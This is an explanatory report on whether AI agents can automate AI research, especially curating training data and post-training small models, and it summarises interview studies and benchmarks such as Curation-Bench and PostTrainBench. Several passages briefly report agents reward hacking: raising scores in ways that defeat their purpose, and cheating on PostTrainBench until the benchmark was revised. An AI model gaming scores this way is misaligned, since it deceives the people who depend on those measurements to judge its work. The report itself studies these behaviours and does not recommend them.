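The best-known statement of this view comes from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. In a November 2025 post, which the publisher O'Reilly quotes, he wrote that ordinary software "easily automates what you can specify", while neural networks, which learn from data, automate "what you can verify". Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026 to use Claude to speed up research on training base models, Fortune (2026) reported.

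The reason for this view is that a model can practise a task if something scores its attempts. According to Karpathy, as quoted by Willison (2025), the model has to be able to start again and make many attempts, and an automated process has to reward each one.

Assigning codes to old hospital notes meets these conditions, because a script can score each answer almost instantly. If a medical coder spent ten minutes checking each answer, a million answers would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work. Neither method requires anyone to write down how coders reach their decisions, but the model gets far more practice with the script.

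A score is also useful after training, because an agent can try many changes and keep the ones that raise it. In Karpathy's "autoresearch" experiment, an agent did this and found settings he had missed despite two decades of experience.

Karpathy doesn't rule out progress on tasks that have no score. In the fuller text of his post, which MarketNews reposted, he says models have to acquire these skills by generalising from other tasks, or by weaker means such as imitation. On the podcast No Priors in March 2026, he said he had seen only a little of this generalisation. He said models could work for hours on a programming task and still tell the same joke about atoms as they did years earlier. Favaro and Clark used jokes to argue the opposite, but they were writing about explaining jokes rather than inventing them. Karpathy also thinks progress depends on what companies choose to train for,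 so models can be weak at skills that aren't hard to check.

A score that is easy to compute helps only if it measures the right thing. Practice against the medical coding reward, for example, would never teach a model to put the principal diagnosis first. Agents may also raise a score in ways that defeat its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. The view is therefore most convincing when people have good reason to trust the score, and designing such a score may take a specialist.

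### The goals that people keep

Karpathy thinks people slow down research with easily measured results when they stay involved in it. He thinks they should set an objective, a metric and some limits, then leave the agent to run. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* also reports his view that researchers at the major labs trust their intuition too much. But in a 2026 talk, which Dubach quotes in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy described himself as a bottleneck in "knowing what are we trying to build, why is it worth doing", which leaving the agent to run would not solve.

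In June 2026, Anthropic described a similar division in its own work. In engineering, people supply the goal and Claude works out the method. In research, Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment. Claude still has large gaps in choosing goals for both kinds of work.

Anthropic compares these levels to stages in a career. A new employee might have to fix a broken export button, while a more experienced one finds out why a network slows down under heavy load. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter.

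Claude can already do some of the work at the middle level. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computers. Claude found the debugging setting responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which would normally take a person two or three days. The engineer had not specified the steps, but it was easy to tell whether the jobs still crashed.

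Anthropic presents choosing goals mainly as a skill that Claude still lacks. But some goals depend on what people want. For example, a hospital has to decide how much revenue it would give up to reduce the legal risk of overcoding. A better model might predict that decision, but the hospital would still have to make it.

### Writing a skill down and checking its result

A skill can be hard to write down but have results that are easy to check, or the reverse. The table rates some steps in AI development on both measures.

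| | Result cheap to check | Result costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| Skill easy to write down | Removing exact duplicates | Applying the different rules for "probable pneumonia" in inpatients and outpatients |
| Skill hard to write down | Tuning a learning rate; setting the data mixture, if small trial runs are reliable | Labelling rare medical cases; deciding what a product should do |

A script can delete exact duplicates, and a second pass can confirm that none are left. A programmer can also write the "probable pneumonia" rule into a script, but a coder would have to read the records to check whether the script applied it correctly.

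The learning rate controls how much each training step changes a model's internal numbers. Training becomes unstable if the rate is too high and takes too long if it is too low. Experienced researchers develop a feel for good values that they would struggle to explain, but a short training run shows whether a new value reduces the error.

The data mixture is a less clear case. A team can train small models on several mixtures and compare their scores, but the best mixture for a small model may not be the best for a large one. The score can also hide a problem, such as a mixture that improves performance on common diagnosis codes but worsens it on rare ones.

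Rare medical cases are hard to check because an expert has to read each record, and a second expert may disagree. Decisions about what a product should do are even harder to check. A company may have to wait a year to learn whether customers find the product useful, and it can't repeat that year with a different product.

A step can also become easier to check. At Oracle Health, for example, a model could check some of its own answers using the expert's lists of common mistakes.

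### Where the predictions differ

This view and the view that domain judgement stays with people lead to different predictions about skills that are hard to write down but easy to check, such as tuning learning rates. People should go on doing this work if machines can use only what experts put into words, but agents should take it over quickly if what matters is how easily results can be checked. Karpathy's experiment supports the second prediction, at least for small models.

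The scoring view is harder to separate from the more modest claim that machines can learn tacit skills from good examples. But a model that imitates experts needs records of their work and will probably end up about as good as they are, while one that practises against a trustworthy score doesn't need those records and may become better than any expert. A company that wanted to automate medical coding might therefore pay coders to build a better test if it held the scoring view, or to produce more examples if it held the modest one.

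Supporters of full automation object that agents won't stay limited to tasks that can be checked. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that AI can be worse at a task without improving more slowly at it. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check. In his view, checkability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on these tasks but take longer. He accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

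Two other writers drew opposite conclusions from the same progress in engineering. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman at the engineering, which would make good ideas more valuable. If Todd and Patel are right, how hard each step is to check determines the order in which agents will take over the steps, but doesn't limit how many they can take over.

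### What AI researchers expected

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) draws on interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers, conducted for the research organisation Epoch AI. Four of them had helped develop large language models at leading companies or in open-source projects. All eight expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on writing and debugging code, with less progress on forming hypotheses and analysing results. Owen placed detailed planning and work on efficiency between these two groups. Debugging was a good candidate for automation partly because it was "easier to verify", so an assistant that sometimes made mistakes could still help.

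The eight disagreed much more about the pace. Two expected agents to carry out experiments from plain-language descriptions within five years. Two others expected only modest help, and one of them thought a productivity gain of 20–50% would be optimistic. The remaining four expected useful assistants but little full automation.

The participants said little about data. Two thought generating or curating it was a promising task for AI, but most predictions were about code. One pointed out that neither of the example tests in the interviews involved creating or curating a dataset, although this takes researchers a lot of effort. Owen's chart lists creating a dataset among the easier tasks to automate and improving one among the uncertain ones. It doesn't separate the engineer's work from the specialist's in either task.

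Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 AI copies that thought 30 times as fast, providing 900 times as much mental labour. Because this scenario assumed full automation, the participants did not predict which steps would be automated first. They estimated that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, and most saw the time and computing power needed for experiments as the main constraint.

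Those answers show that checking a result can be expensive even when no human is needed, because it may require a costly training run. One participant said AI workers could improve data curation, among other things, but would need computing power to test the changes. Another warned that some methods fail on small models but work on large ones. This also makes small trials of a data mixture less reliable. A third remark about data was that in robotics, measurements from the physical world would still arrive slowly.

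Both samples are small, and Forethought's interviewers recruited people they already knew, who probably expected faster progress than most researchers do. But a larger study found much the same order. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 17 of them expected models to become very good at coding first and then at AI research. These 25 were among 182 people invited, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject.

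### What has happened since

Coding did come first, and sooner than most of Owen's participants expected. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. Since Claude can also carry out well-specified experiments, the most optimistic forecast has largely come true at one company in about two years. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce four times as much. Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower, but even a doubling would be well above the 20–50% increase that one of Owen's participants called optimistic.

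Agents have made less progress towards running the whole process. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, pointed out that the highest level of automation on Anthropic's chart was still at 0%. He expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, while people keep the essential, hard-to-formalise work between tasks.

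Outsiders can't examine much of the evidence. The independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

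Agents' early success in coding also doesn't show which view is right. Programming is both well documented and easy to check, so supporters of all three views could have expected agents to learn it early. Data work is a better test because it includes steps from every part of the table, but the interviews barely covered it.

### Questions that evidence could answer

The three views lead to different expectations on these questions:

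- Can an agent prepare training data for a specialist product without a specialist's help, and produce a model that specialists judge to be just as good?
- If a result is cheap to check, can agents do better than experts at a skill nobody has written down, such as setting a data mixture?
- Can an agent build a whole system from a general goal, or does it succeed only when people have divided the work into steps and supplied a score for each?
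- Does practice on tasks with quick scores make agents better at choosing experiments, where the value of a choice may take months to appear?
- Can agents judge work in a specialist field as reliably as specialists do, including errors that the existing tests miss?
- As agents take over more steps, do people have less work left, or do they spend the time they save on checking results and on new tasks?

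## Can agents choose and prepare training data?

Since May 2026, researchers have published several experiments in which an agent prepares training data and they judge its usefulness by the test scores of a model trained on it. Agents have done well at choosing and mixing public data when they have a score to guide them, but their results have been much less consistent when they write new examples. None of the experiments tested agents on a company's private, poorly documented records.

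An earlier benchmark, DCA-Bench (Huang and colleagues, 2024), gave agents the narrower task of finding hidden faults in a dataset. *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares such benchmarks and reports that DCA-Bench did not require agents to revise their work after feedback. An agent could therefore do well by finding faults, without showing that it could improve the data enough to produce a better model.

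### The curation loop

People who choose training data work largely by trial and error, because no single method suits every collection. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, built a benchmark called Curation-Bench around this loop:

1. The agent inspects the pool of candidate examples and the results of earlier attempts.
2. It writes a data policy, which is an explicit procedure for turning the pool into a training set. A simple policy might take the same number of examples from each source.
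3. It runs the policy to build the set. Software then checks the set's size and format, and looks for test questions that have leaked into it.
4. A fixed program trains the model on the set.
5. The agent reads the model's score on each test.
6. It revises the policy and tries again.

The agent controls only the data. If *M* is the starting model, *D* the pool and *π* the policy, the score is

S(π) = Evaluate(Train(M, π(D)))

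and the agent looks for the policy with the highest score that stays within a limit on the number of examples. Since the training and evaluation never change, a higher score must come from better data or from luck.

### Choosing 10,000 examples from 665,000

In the main experiment, agents chose 10,000 examples from LLaVA-665K, a public collection of about 665,000 instructions and answers, most of them about images. The fixed program trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on these examples and tested it on eight benchmarks. The agents were ordinary coding agents with no special guidance on data, and they had ten attempts per session.

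The model averaged 28.8 before this training and 37.1 after training on the whole collection. The best agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Opus 4.7 model. It averaged 33.7 over three sessions, so with 1.5% of the data it recovered

(33.7 − 28.8) ÷ (37.1 − 28.8) = 4.9 ÷ 8.3 ≈ 59%

of the improvement from using everything. The table compares this with other ways of choosing, including two published methods called ICONS and ARDS.

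| How the examples were chosen | Examples | Average score | Share of full improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 28.8 | 0% |
| At random, average of ten sets | 10,000 | 31.9 | 37% |
| At random, best of ten sets | 10,000 | 32.5 | 45% |
| ARDS | 10,000 | 33.2 | 53% |
| ICONS | 10,000 | 33.3 | 54% |
| Claude Code without guidance, average | 10,000 | 33.7 | 59% |
| Whole collection | 665,000 | 37.1 | 100% |

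Training on any 10,000 examples accounts for much of the 59%. An agent with ten attempts also has ten chances to score well by luck, so the fairest comparison is with the best of ten random sets. The agent's choices added 1.2 points over that baseline. The gain is still useful, because random selection needed 100,000 examples to reach the same score.

The best agent's lead over the published methods is much smaller. Another published method, LESS, reached 33.6, though it used ten times as much computing to choose the examples as to do the final training. Each agent had only three sessions, and the typical spread was 0.3 points, so it is safer to say that the best agent matched these methods than that it beat them. The other three agents averaged between 32.8 and 33.3.

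The agent had a clearer lead in a second experiment, which trained a small model to match images with captions. The model scored 0.166 when trained on the agent's data, compared with 0.147 using the best published filter and 0.134 using the unfiltered collection.

These results fit the view that agents can take over a step once its result is easy to check. The agents found a good mixture by trial and error, without being told how to set one. But the same eight benchmarks guided the agents and supplied the final score, so some of the gain may not carry over to other tests. Kang and colleagues also compared the agents with fixed methods rather than with an experienced researcher who had the same ten attempts, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents are better than experts at this work.

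### Trying new kinds of policy

The agents ran the loop very reliably, causing fewer than ten crashes in more than 500 attempts. They were worse at coming up with new ideas. Kang and colleagues report that in a typical session, only about two of the ten attempts tried a new kind of policy. The average across Claude Code's sessions was 27%, although a language model classified the attempts and another judge might classify some of them differently.

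In one session, Claude Code began by balancing the sources and leaving out examples with no image, and scored 33.06. It then favoured long answers, and the score fell. After that, it changed almost nothing but the number of examples from each source. For instance, the sixth attempt took 2,500 examples from one source and 1,875 from each of the others, and the tenth slightly increased the share from two sources of questions. The final score was 33.74, a gain of about 0.7 points after nine further attempts.

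Making small changes to a good policy is a sensible way to use ten attempts, since such changes rarely do much damage. But a researcher would probably have asked whether source proportions were the right thing to adjust. Kang and colleagues call this difference an "execution–research gap".

The researchers then tried four kinds of guidance. A list of possible strategies raised the share of new policies to 43%, but the best score stayed at 34.0, which Claude Code had already reached without guidance. Optional summaries of research papers didn't improve the best score either. The third kind required the agent to state its evidence and a hypothesis before every attempt. The agent's reasoning became much better supported, but the average score fell to 32.9.

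The fourth version required the agent to pick a published method for every attempt, explain why it applied, and adapt it into working code. In this version, 67% of attempts tried a new kind of policy, and the best session reached 34.9. The winning policy relied on loss, a number that is high when a model predicts the recorded answer badly. Following a published method called EL2N, it favoured examples with high loss, since a model has little to learn from those it already predicts well. It also removed the roughly 5% of examples whose answers had the highest loss, because an answer that is very hard to predict may be nonsense. No person designed this combination, which recovered about 73% of the full improvement and beat ICONS and ARDS even when those methods could choose 100,000 examples.

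However, 34.9 was the best score from three sessions under the rule. Another session scored only 32.6, and the average was 34.0, just 0.3 above the agent without guidance. With the rule, the agent could get an excellent result, but not reliably. It also combined methods that people had invented, so this is better evidence that it can adapt existing ideas than that it can come up with new ones.

The winning policy could also fail on data such as hospital notes, where a high loss might mean a rare diagnosis that the model needs to learn or a wrong code that it should never see. A 5% cut-off can't separate the two. Test scores can show which cut-off works better, but only if the codes in the test are right.

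Average scores also kept rising as Kang and colleagues extended the agent's sessions from 10 attempts to 50. In a separate experiment, they let the agent use another model to rewrite examples, and the agent scored 34.7 after 20 attempts. The result depended heavily on the rewriting model. With a weaker one, the agent reached only 33.6 after 25 attempts.

### Changing the harness

If instructions can change how widely an agent searches, a harness built for data research might do more. DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, tested this in *DataSmith* (August 2026), which describes a harness of the same name and a benchmark called CurateBench. In CurateBench, agents try to improve three small base models on four tests of maths, programming and tool use. They may download public datasets or generate new examples, and they can train a model up to 20 times, always with the same training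 method.

The DataSmith harness divides the work among several agents. One sets the research direction, while others look for datasets, diagnose the trained model's mistakes and generate examples. The harness records every experiment so that the agents can return to an earlier branch. DatologyAI compared DataSmith with plain Claude Code, which had the same data tools, running both with four language models on each of the three base models. DataSmith did better in all twelve comparisons, by an average of 5.1 percentage points. GLM 5.2 in DataSmith beat Opus 5 in Claude Code on all three base models, although Opus 5 was the strongest and most expensive model in the comparison.

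Like the agents Kang and colleagues observed, the plain agents tended to adjust the mixture and train again, and in nine of the twelve runs they added no new data. DataSmith tried 6.6 times as many new datasets and 1.8 times as many research ideas. It also used 2.6 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) on reasoning, so part of its advantage may come from more reasoning rather than better organisation.

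DatologyAI has a stake in these results, but a university-led team found a similar effect. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran one language model in three general-purpose harnesses to choose training data. The data it chose in OpenAI's Codex improved a small base model by 4.3 points, compared with 2.6 in Claude Code and 0.2 in CheetahClaw, an open-source harness. They ran each combination only once, so the exact order may not hold, but the differences are large compared with most gains in this field.

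Good harnesses make agents more capable without a new model, which supports the view that full automation is possible. But people still contribute by writing their research judgement into the harness, as in the advice to "look for new data before adjusting the mixture". DatologyAI says that human researchers largely designed the process that DataSmith follows.

### Writing new examples

A company often has plenty of documents but no questions and answers to train on. *DataPrep-Bench* (Liang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can produce them. The researchers collected source material in six fields, mostly textbooks, and had twelve systems turn it into questions and answers. Some systems were agents, while others were fixed workflows or single requests to a language model. The researchers trained two models on the new examples together with 15,000 general instructions, and compared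 the results with training on the general instructions alone.

The new examples often made the models worse. In science, examples from each of the twelve systems lowered both models' scores. In law, examples from three of the agents cut one model's average from 74.5 to about 57 but slightly raised the other's. No one could have predicted both results from the examples alone, because the value of a training set depends on what the model already knows.

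The most striking success was in finance, where Liang and colleagues gave an agent written rules on what makes a valid example. The agent's data raised one model's average from 15.1 to 34.2, while an automated workflow called DataFlow-Skill raised it to 36.5. The agent's data lowered the other model's average from 57.8 to 55.5.

Unlike the agents in Curation-Bench, these agents could not train a model, read the scores and revise. The agents in *Exploring Autonomous Agentic Data Engineering for Model Specialization* (Luo, Ru and colleagues, 2026) could. Each agent wrote a program that used a larger "teacher" model to generate questions and answers for training a smaller "student" model. The agent could see the student's score and mistakes on a public test, but the final result came from a hidden test.

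The best agent working from scratch, which used GPT-5.2, improved the student by an average of 57.29% relative to its starting scores. The student's accuracy rose from 16.7% to 28.6% in science, from 21.2% to 31.9% in programming and from 39.9% to 60.1% in finance, an average of about 14 percentage points. When the same agent had to produce its data without feedback, the relative gain was still 40.73%.

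Luo and colleagues also compared the agent with people's work in science:

| Source of the training data | Relative gain |
|---|---|
| Workflow designed by people, with no starting questions | 66% |
| Agent, with no starting questions | 77% |
| Examples that people collected and selected | 85% |
| Agent, with 1,000 questions from that collection | 93% |

The agent designed a better workflow than people had, but it produced better data than they did only when it used their questions. This comparison is somewhat biased towards the agent because its figures come from its best attempt. The agent's examples were about as difficult as the human ones but more repetitive.

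Some of the failures were mistakes that a specialist would probably have caught. One agent put half of its science examples into five narrow topics, and the student model got worse at everything else. Another created new programming problems by changing the numbers in old ones without considering what they were for, so many no longer made sense. The method also relies on a teacher model that can already answer most of the questions. It can pass on what the teacher learned from public text, but not a hospital's unwritten reason for preferring one diagnosis code over another.

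### Writing tasks of the right difficulty

Reinforcement learning needs training environments, which are simulated tasks with a scoring rule. In *AutoDataBench*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents an existing task and records of a model attempting it. Each agent had 45 minutes to write one new task that would exercise the weaknesses the model showed in those attempts.

A new task had to meet three conditions. It had to work and be more than a copy, and it had to bring out the weaknesses in question. The model also had to solve it between one and four times in six attempts, since a model learns little from a task that it always or never solves. The score was

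validity × difficulty × coverage of the weaknesses

where validity and difficulty were each either 0 or 1, so an unsuitable task scored nothing however good it was in other ways.

No agent averaged more than 20 out of 100. The agents were good at finding the weaknesses, and the tasks that met the other two conditions covered most of those weaknesses. But at least three-quarters of all tasks were too easy or too hard. The agent that most often reached the right difficulty did so mainly by staying close to the original, and more than half of those tasks failed the validity check.

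Judging a task's difficulty is a skill that is hard to write down but easy to check, because anyone can run the model on the task six times. Agents should improve at it if they have time to test and revise. The strongest agent's score rose substantially when it had four times as long, but the cost of each usable task barely changed. Agents can currently replace some of the experts who write these tasks if a company is willing to pay for many rejected attempts.

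### Learning from results

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CurateEvo*, designed a system that concentrates on the revision step. An agent reads records of a trained model's failures, looks for patterns such as choosing the wrong tool, and rewrites the program that prepares the data. It then looks for examples to remove. The system judges each program ρ by

J(ρ) = P(ρ) − 0.3 × C(ρ)

where *P* is the trained model's performance on a development set and *C* is a measure of how much training data the program keeps. If a new version doesn't improve *J*, the system returns to the old one.

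After three rounds, CurateEvo beat the best earlier result on each of three tests of tool use, by an average of 3.2 points with human-labelled records and 2.7 with logs from real users. Although the logs were much messier, the model trained on them scored less than three points below the one trained on labelled records. This is some of the best evidence that an agent can clean up imperfect data.

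Better training data may not explain the lead, however, because CurateEvo also builds a memory of useful information that the model can consult during the test. Without the memory, its average on the labelled records falls from 50.3 to 47.6, while the best earlier results average 47.2. With the real logs, CurateEvo without the memory falls slightly behind the best earlier results. Removing the step that learns from failures lowers its score by about seven points, so the agent's revisions matter a great deal to this system, but they don't make its training data clearly better than what people had already designed.

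Other agents have had trouble using feedback over many rounds. Meng and colleagues tested four agents on six benchmarks each, and in 14 of the 24 combinations the agent improved on its first valid attempt. Of the 23 searches that continued after their best result, 18 ended with a lower score and the other five only matched that result. The extra rounds waste computing power, but a script can limit the harm by saving the best version.

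Choosing the best version is harder when a model has several uses. In the ParetoRSI-Gym experiments, agents searched Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets, for examples in maths, programming, finance, medicine and science. They saw scores on one set of questions, and the researchers measured the result on another. The strongest agent, Opus 5 in Claude Code, gained an average of 2.3 points across the five fields. This estimate is more realistic than many of the others because the agent never saw the final questions.

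The results behind the average vary widely. On one base model, the agent raised the medical score from 23.7 to 38.5, but the maths score fell by 4.3 points. Part of the medical gain came from learning to finish an answer with the letter of an option, which helps in a multiple-choice test but not in clinical work. Somebody also has to decide whether the medical gain is worth the loss in maths, which depends on what the product is for.

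The agents didn't adapt their choices much to the model they were training, either. Wang and colleagues measured the overlap between two lists of datasets by dividing the number of datasets on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap was 0.24 between runs by the same agent and 0.07 between runs by different agents. The same-agent figure was no higher when the runs also shared a base model, so each agent seems to have favourite datasets. A human expert might too, but a good one would notice that a model weak in maths needs different data from one weak in medicine.

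### Predicting whether data will help

Agents could search more cheaply if they could judge a dataset without training a model on it. Liang and colleagues tested 18 measures that might make this possible. The best one compares a new dataset with a trusted reference dataset in the same field. It converts every example into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then calculates

distance² = average similarity within the new set + average similarity within the reference set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

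A small distance means the sets are alike. In maths, science and medicine, the measure's correlation with the trained models' scores was above 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match. All 18 measures performed poorly in finance and law.

A reliable measure would make more data work easy to check. But somebody has to choose the reference dataset, and an agent that copied the dataset's style would score well even if it got the facts wrong. In a specialist field, an expert would then choose the reference instead of judging individual examples. That would be less work for the expert, but the choice would affect everything the agent made afterwards.

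### From public collections to company data

In these experiments, agents selected, mixed, rewrote and generated examples, and were judged by a fixed score. Most of the experiments relied on a lot of earlier human work. Other people had already obtained the LLaVA images, written the textbooks and published the datasets on Hugging Face, usually with a description of their contents. Researchers had also chosen the tests that defined success.

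A company's own records present the problems Constantin described, such as reluctant owners and columns that only one engineer understands. None of the experiments required an agent to negotiate for private data, ask an employee what a field meant or establish whether the company could legally train on a customer's records. Agents may turn out to be good at some of these tasks, but a high score on Curation-Bench isn't evidence either way.

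*PrepBench* (2026), the closest evidence on unclear meanings, tested how well ten language models could turn a request in ordinary language into a program that cleaned and combined data. The best model, GPT-5.1-Codex, got 54.9% right. When the researchers removed the ambiguity from the requests, it got 85.3% right. This eliminated about two-thirds of its errors, so working out what the person wanted was a bigger obstacle than the programming.

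In a company, nobody would have prepared the clearer request in advance. An agent would have to notice the ambiguity, find the right person and ask a useful question. The missing information is mostly relational knowledge in Collins's sense, so a machine could in principle collect it. But the agent gets no error message when it guesses wrongly. If it deletes one of two identical sensor columns, the program will still run and the score may not change until the factory alters a setting.

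Comparing an agent that can question a coder with one that cannot would be a start. To settle how much of this work needs people, a hospital and a factory could each give the same raw records, computing power and deadline to three teams:

- an agent that can read the records but cannot contact anyone
- an agent that can also send questions to staff
- a human data team that includes a specialist.

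Staff would first privately list the faults they already knew about, such as missing records or columns with misleading names. The researchers would record how many minutes employees spent answering each team. They would then train identical models and have specialists judge them blind on new cases. A lawyer would check whether each team had used records the company had no right to use. The new cases should come from several months later, after something in the hospital or factory had changed, because faults in data can take a long time to appear.

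If the agent without contact matched the human team, this step would not need a specialist. If only the agent that asked questions did, the step would still depend on people's knowledge, and the time they spent answering would indicate how much work remained for them. If both agents did worse than the team, the researchers could check which known faults the agent that asked questions had missed. If it never asked about a misleading column, it would need better research judgement. If it asked, got a clear answer and still prepared worse data, it would lack knowledge that the specialist could not put into words.

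## Can agents train models on their own?

In most of the data experiments, researchers kept the training program fixed and let the agent change only the examples. An agent that trains a model on its own also has to choose a method, set its parameters, notice when something goes wrong, find the cause and decide when to stop. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as more than a coding problem, because the agent has to plan repeated attempts, keep training jobs stable and track its experiments for many hours.

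Agents can now do all of this with small models. On the main benchmark, a leading agent closes about 60% of the gap between a base model and the developer's finished version. Agents are much less reliable at reinforcement learning, and some have raised their scores by cheating.

### What a training run involves

The agent first chooses supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or both in sequence. It also decides whether to update all of the model's weights or use LoRA, which freezes them and trains a much smaller set of added weights. LoRA needs less memory but can change the model less. The agent then sets the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes through the data.

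During training, the agent can watch whether the error falls, but a falling error doesn't guarantee a useful model. For example, a base model continues whatever text it receives, so to become an assistant it has to learn to produce a special marker when its answer is complete. If the agent sets this marker up wrongly, the trained model may give the right answer and then keep writing until it reaches its length limit.

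The cause of a training failure can be hard to identify from its symptoms. WalkingLabs' *10.3 Benchmarks and Case Studies*, a course text, describes an unstable reinforcement learning run. The team eventually found that the software generating the model's answers supported a component called attention sinks, but the training software did not. Training became stable once they added the missing code. The course advises testing the training software on a simple task, such as school arithmetic, before trying one with many steps.

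A lot of this know-how can go into written instructions. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 training sessions run by leading models, then another 100 after adding advice about common mistakes. Sessions that used too little data fell from 22 to 3, and sessions that ended without a final model fell from 4 to 0. Agents evidently don't always apply correct advice, though. They were also told to check special markers, yet the number of sessions whose models failed to stop properly fell only from 23 to 14.

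### Ten hours on one processor

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could improve a base model on their own. Each agent got a base model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI, but no training data or starter code. It had to raise the model's score as much as it could without training on the test questions or submitting a different model. There were four base models, with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and each was paired with all seven tests, giving 28 pairings. The tests covered school arithmetic, competition maths, graduate-level science, programming, tool use, creative writing and health advice.

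In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's Gemma-3-4B to program. The base model got none of 20 trial questions right. The agent found a public dataset, wrote a training script and added a filter to remove more than 70 known test problems. Its first training run, on 203,178 examples, timed out after almost six hours at 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained successfully. When the new model would not load, the agent found that a configuration file was missing and downloaded it. The model scored 28.7%, and a final run on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%.

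The agent recovered well, but it had wasted more than half of its time on a job that needed nearly 15 hours. The job's speed in the first few minutes was enough to predict this, and an experienced engineer would probably have stopped it then.

Rank and colleagues combine the seven tests into one score. The weight of each test is proportional to

1 ÷ (official score − base score)

where the official score belongs to the version that the model's developer trained and released. A point gained in competition maths therefore counts about three times as much as a point gained in tool use, where official versions are far ahead of base models.

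The table includes later results from version 1.1 of the benchmark, which its team released in July 2026 to make reward hacking harder. Gao and colleagues list these official scores in their November paper. The last column shows what share of the gap between the base models and the official versions each agent closed.

| Who trained the models | Score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base models) | 7.5 | 0% |
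| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1 | 22% |
| Nobody, but with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (version 1.1) | 28.6 | 48% |
| Kimi K3 (version 1.1) | 32.0 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (version 1.1) | 33.8 | 60% |
| The models' developers | 51.1 | 100% |

Only about six months separated Sonnet 4.5 from Opus 4.6, and scores have kept rising. The benchmark changed in between, so the trend is approximate. Companies have released stronger models since Opus 4.8, so the current best score is probably higher.

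The early gains are less impressive than they look, because base models often get an answer right but give it in the wrong format. Showing them a few worked examples raised the average score to 18.1 without any training. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. The best agents now score higher than that.

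By the benchmark's weights, about a third of Opus 4.6's gain came from tool use, where the average score rose from 1.5% to 75.9%. Another quarter came from the science test, where the average rose from 8.5% to 25.5%. That test is multiple choice, and random guessing would score 25%, so the models may have learned little more than to pick an option.

These results also count against the view that agents take over whatever can be scored, because fast, automatic scoring wasn't enough by itself for Opus 4.6 to do well. Every test was scored automatically, but Opus 4.6 closed 89% of the gap in tool use, 12% in competition maths and 9% in creative writing. A language model graded the writing, which may have made that score harder to learn from, but a script can check a competition maths answer in a fraction of a second. Small models may be hard to improve at competition maths in ten hours, whoever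 trains them.

### Where agents beat the developers

Agent-trained models outperformed the official versions in three of the pairings of model and test that Rank and colleagues highlight. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of tool use, compared with 67% for Google's own version. An agent brought SmolLM3-3B to 91% on the same test, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's own version. On the science test, an agent brought Gemma-3-4B to 33%, compared with 31% for Google's version.

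The SmolLM3 result is the most striking because Hugging Face had specifically trained that model to use tools. The science result is weak evidence because the test has 448 questions, and chance could easily produce a two-point difference, especially in the best of many runs.

Google and Hugging Face also had a harder job, because they wanted models that could hold a conversation, reason, write code and avoid harmful answers. Each agent trained a model for one test and could let its other abilities get worse. Official training typically takes thousands of processor hours, so ten hours of narrow training is not a substitute for it.

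A company with a specialist product may want this kind of narrow training, though. For example, a hospital's model for coding diagnoses doesn't need to write stories. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for medical coding, and PostTrainBench includes a model of the same family and size. These experiments are close to such a company's real task, provided the company has a more trustworthy score than the medical coding reward.

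### Teaching a model to run the training

Experiments with RSI-Dojo suggest that models can learn to run training jobs from examples. Gao and colleagues built a program that turned published research papers and existing tests into 281 practice tasks, each with data and a score. Leading models attempted the tasks, and the researchers kept 324 sessions that avoided a list of known mistakes and produced a measurable improvement. They then fine-tuned a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to imitate those sessions.

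After this training, the model's PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1 to 30.0, slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.8 in the same set-up. The number of pairings in which the model completed at least one valid training run rose from 15 to all 28.

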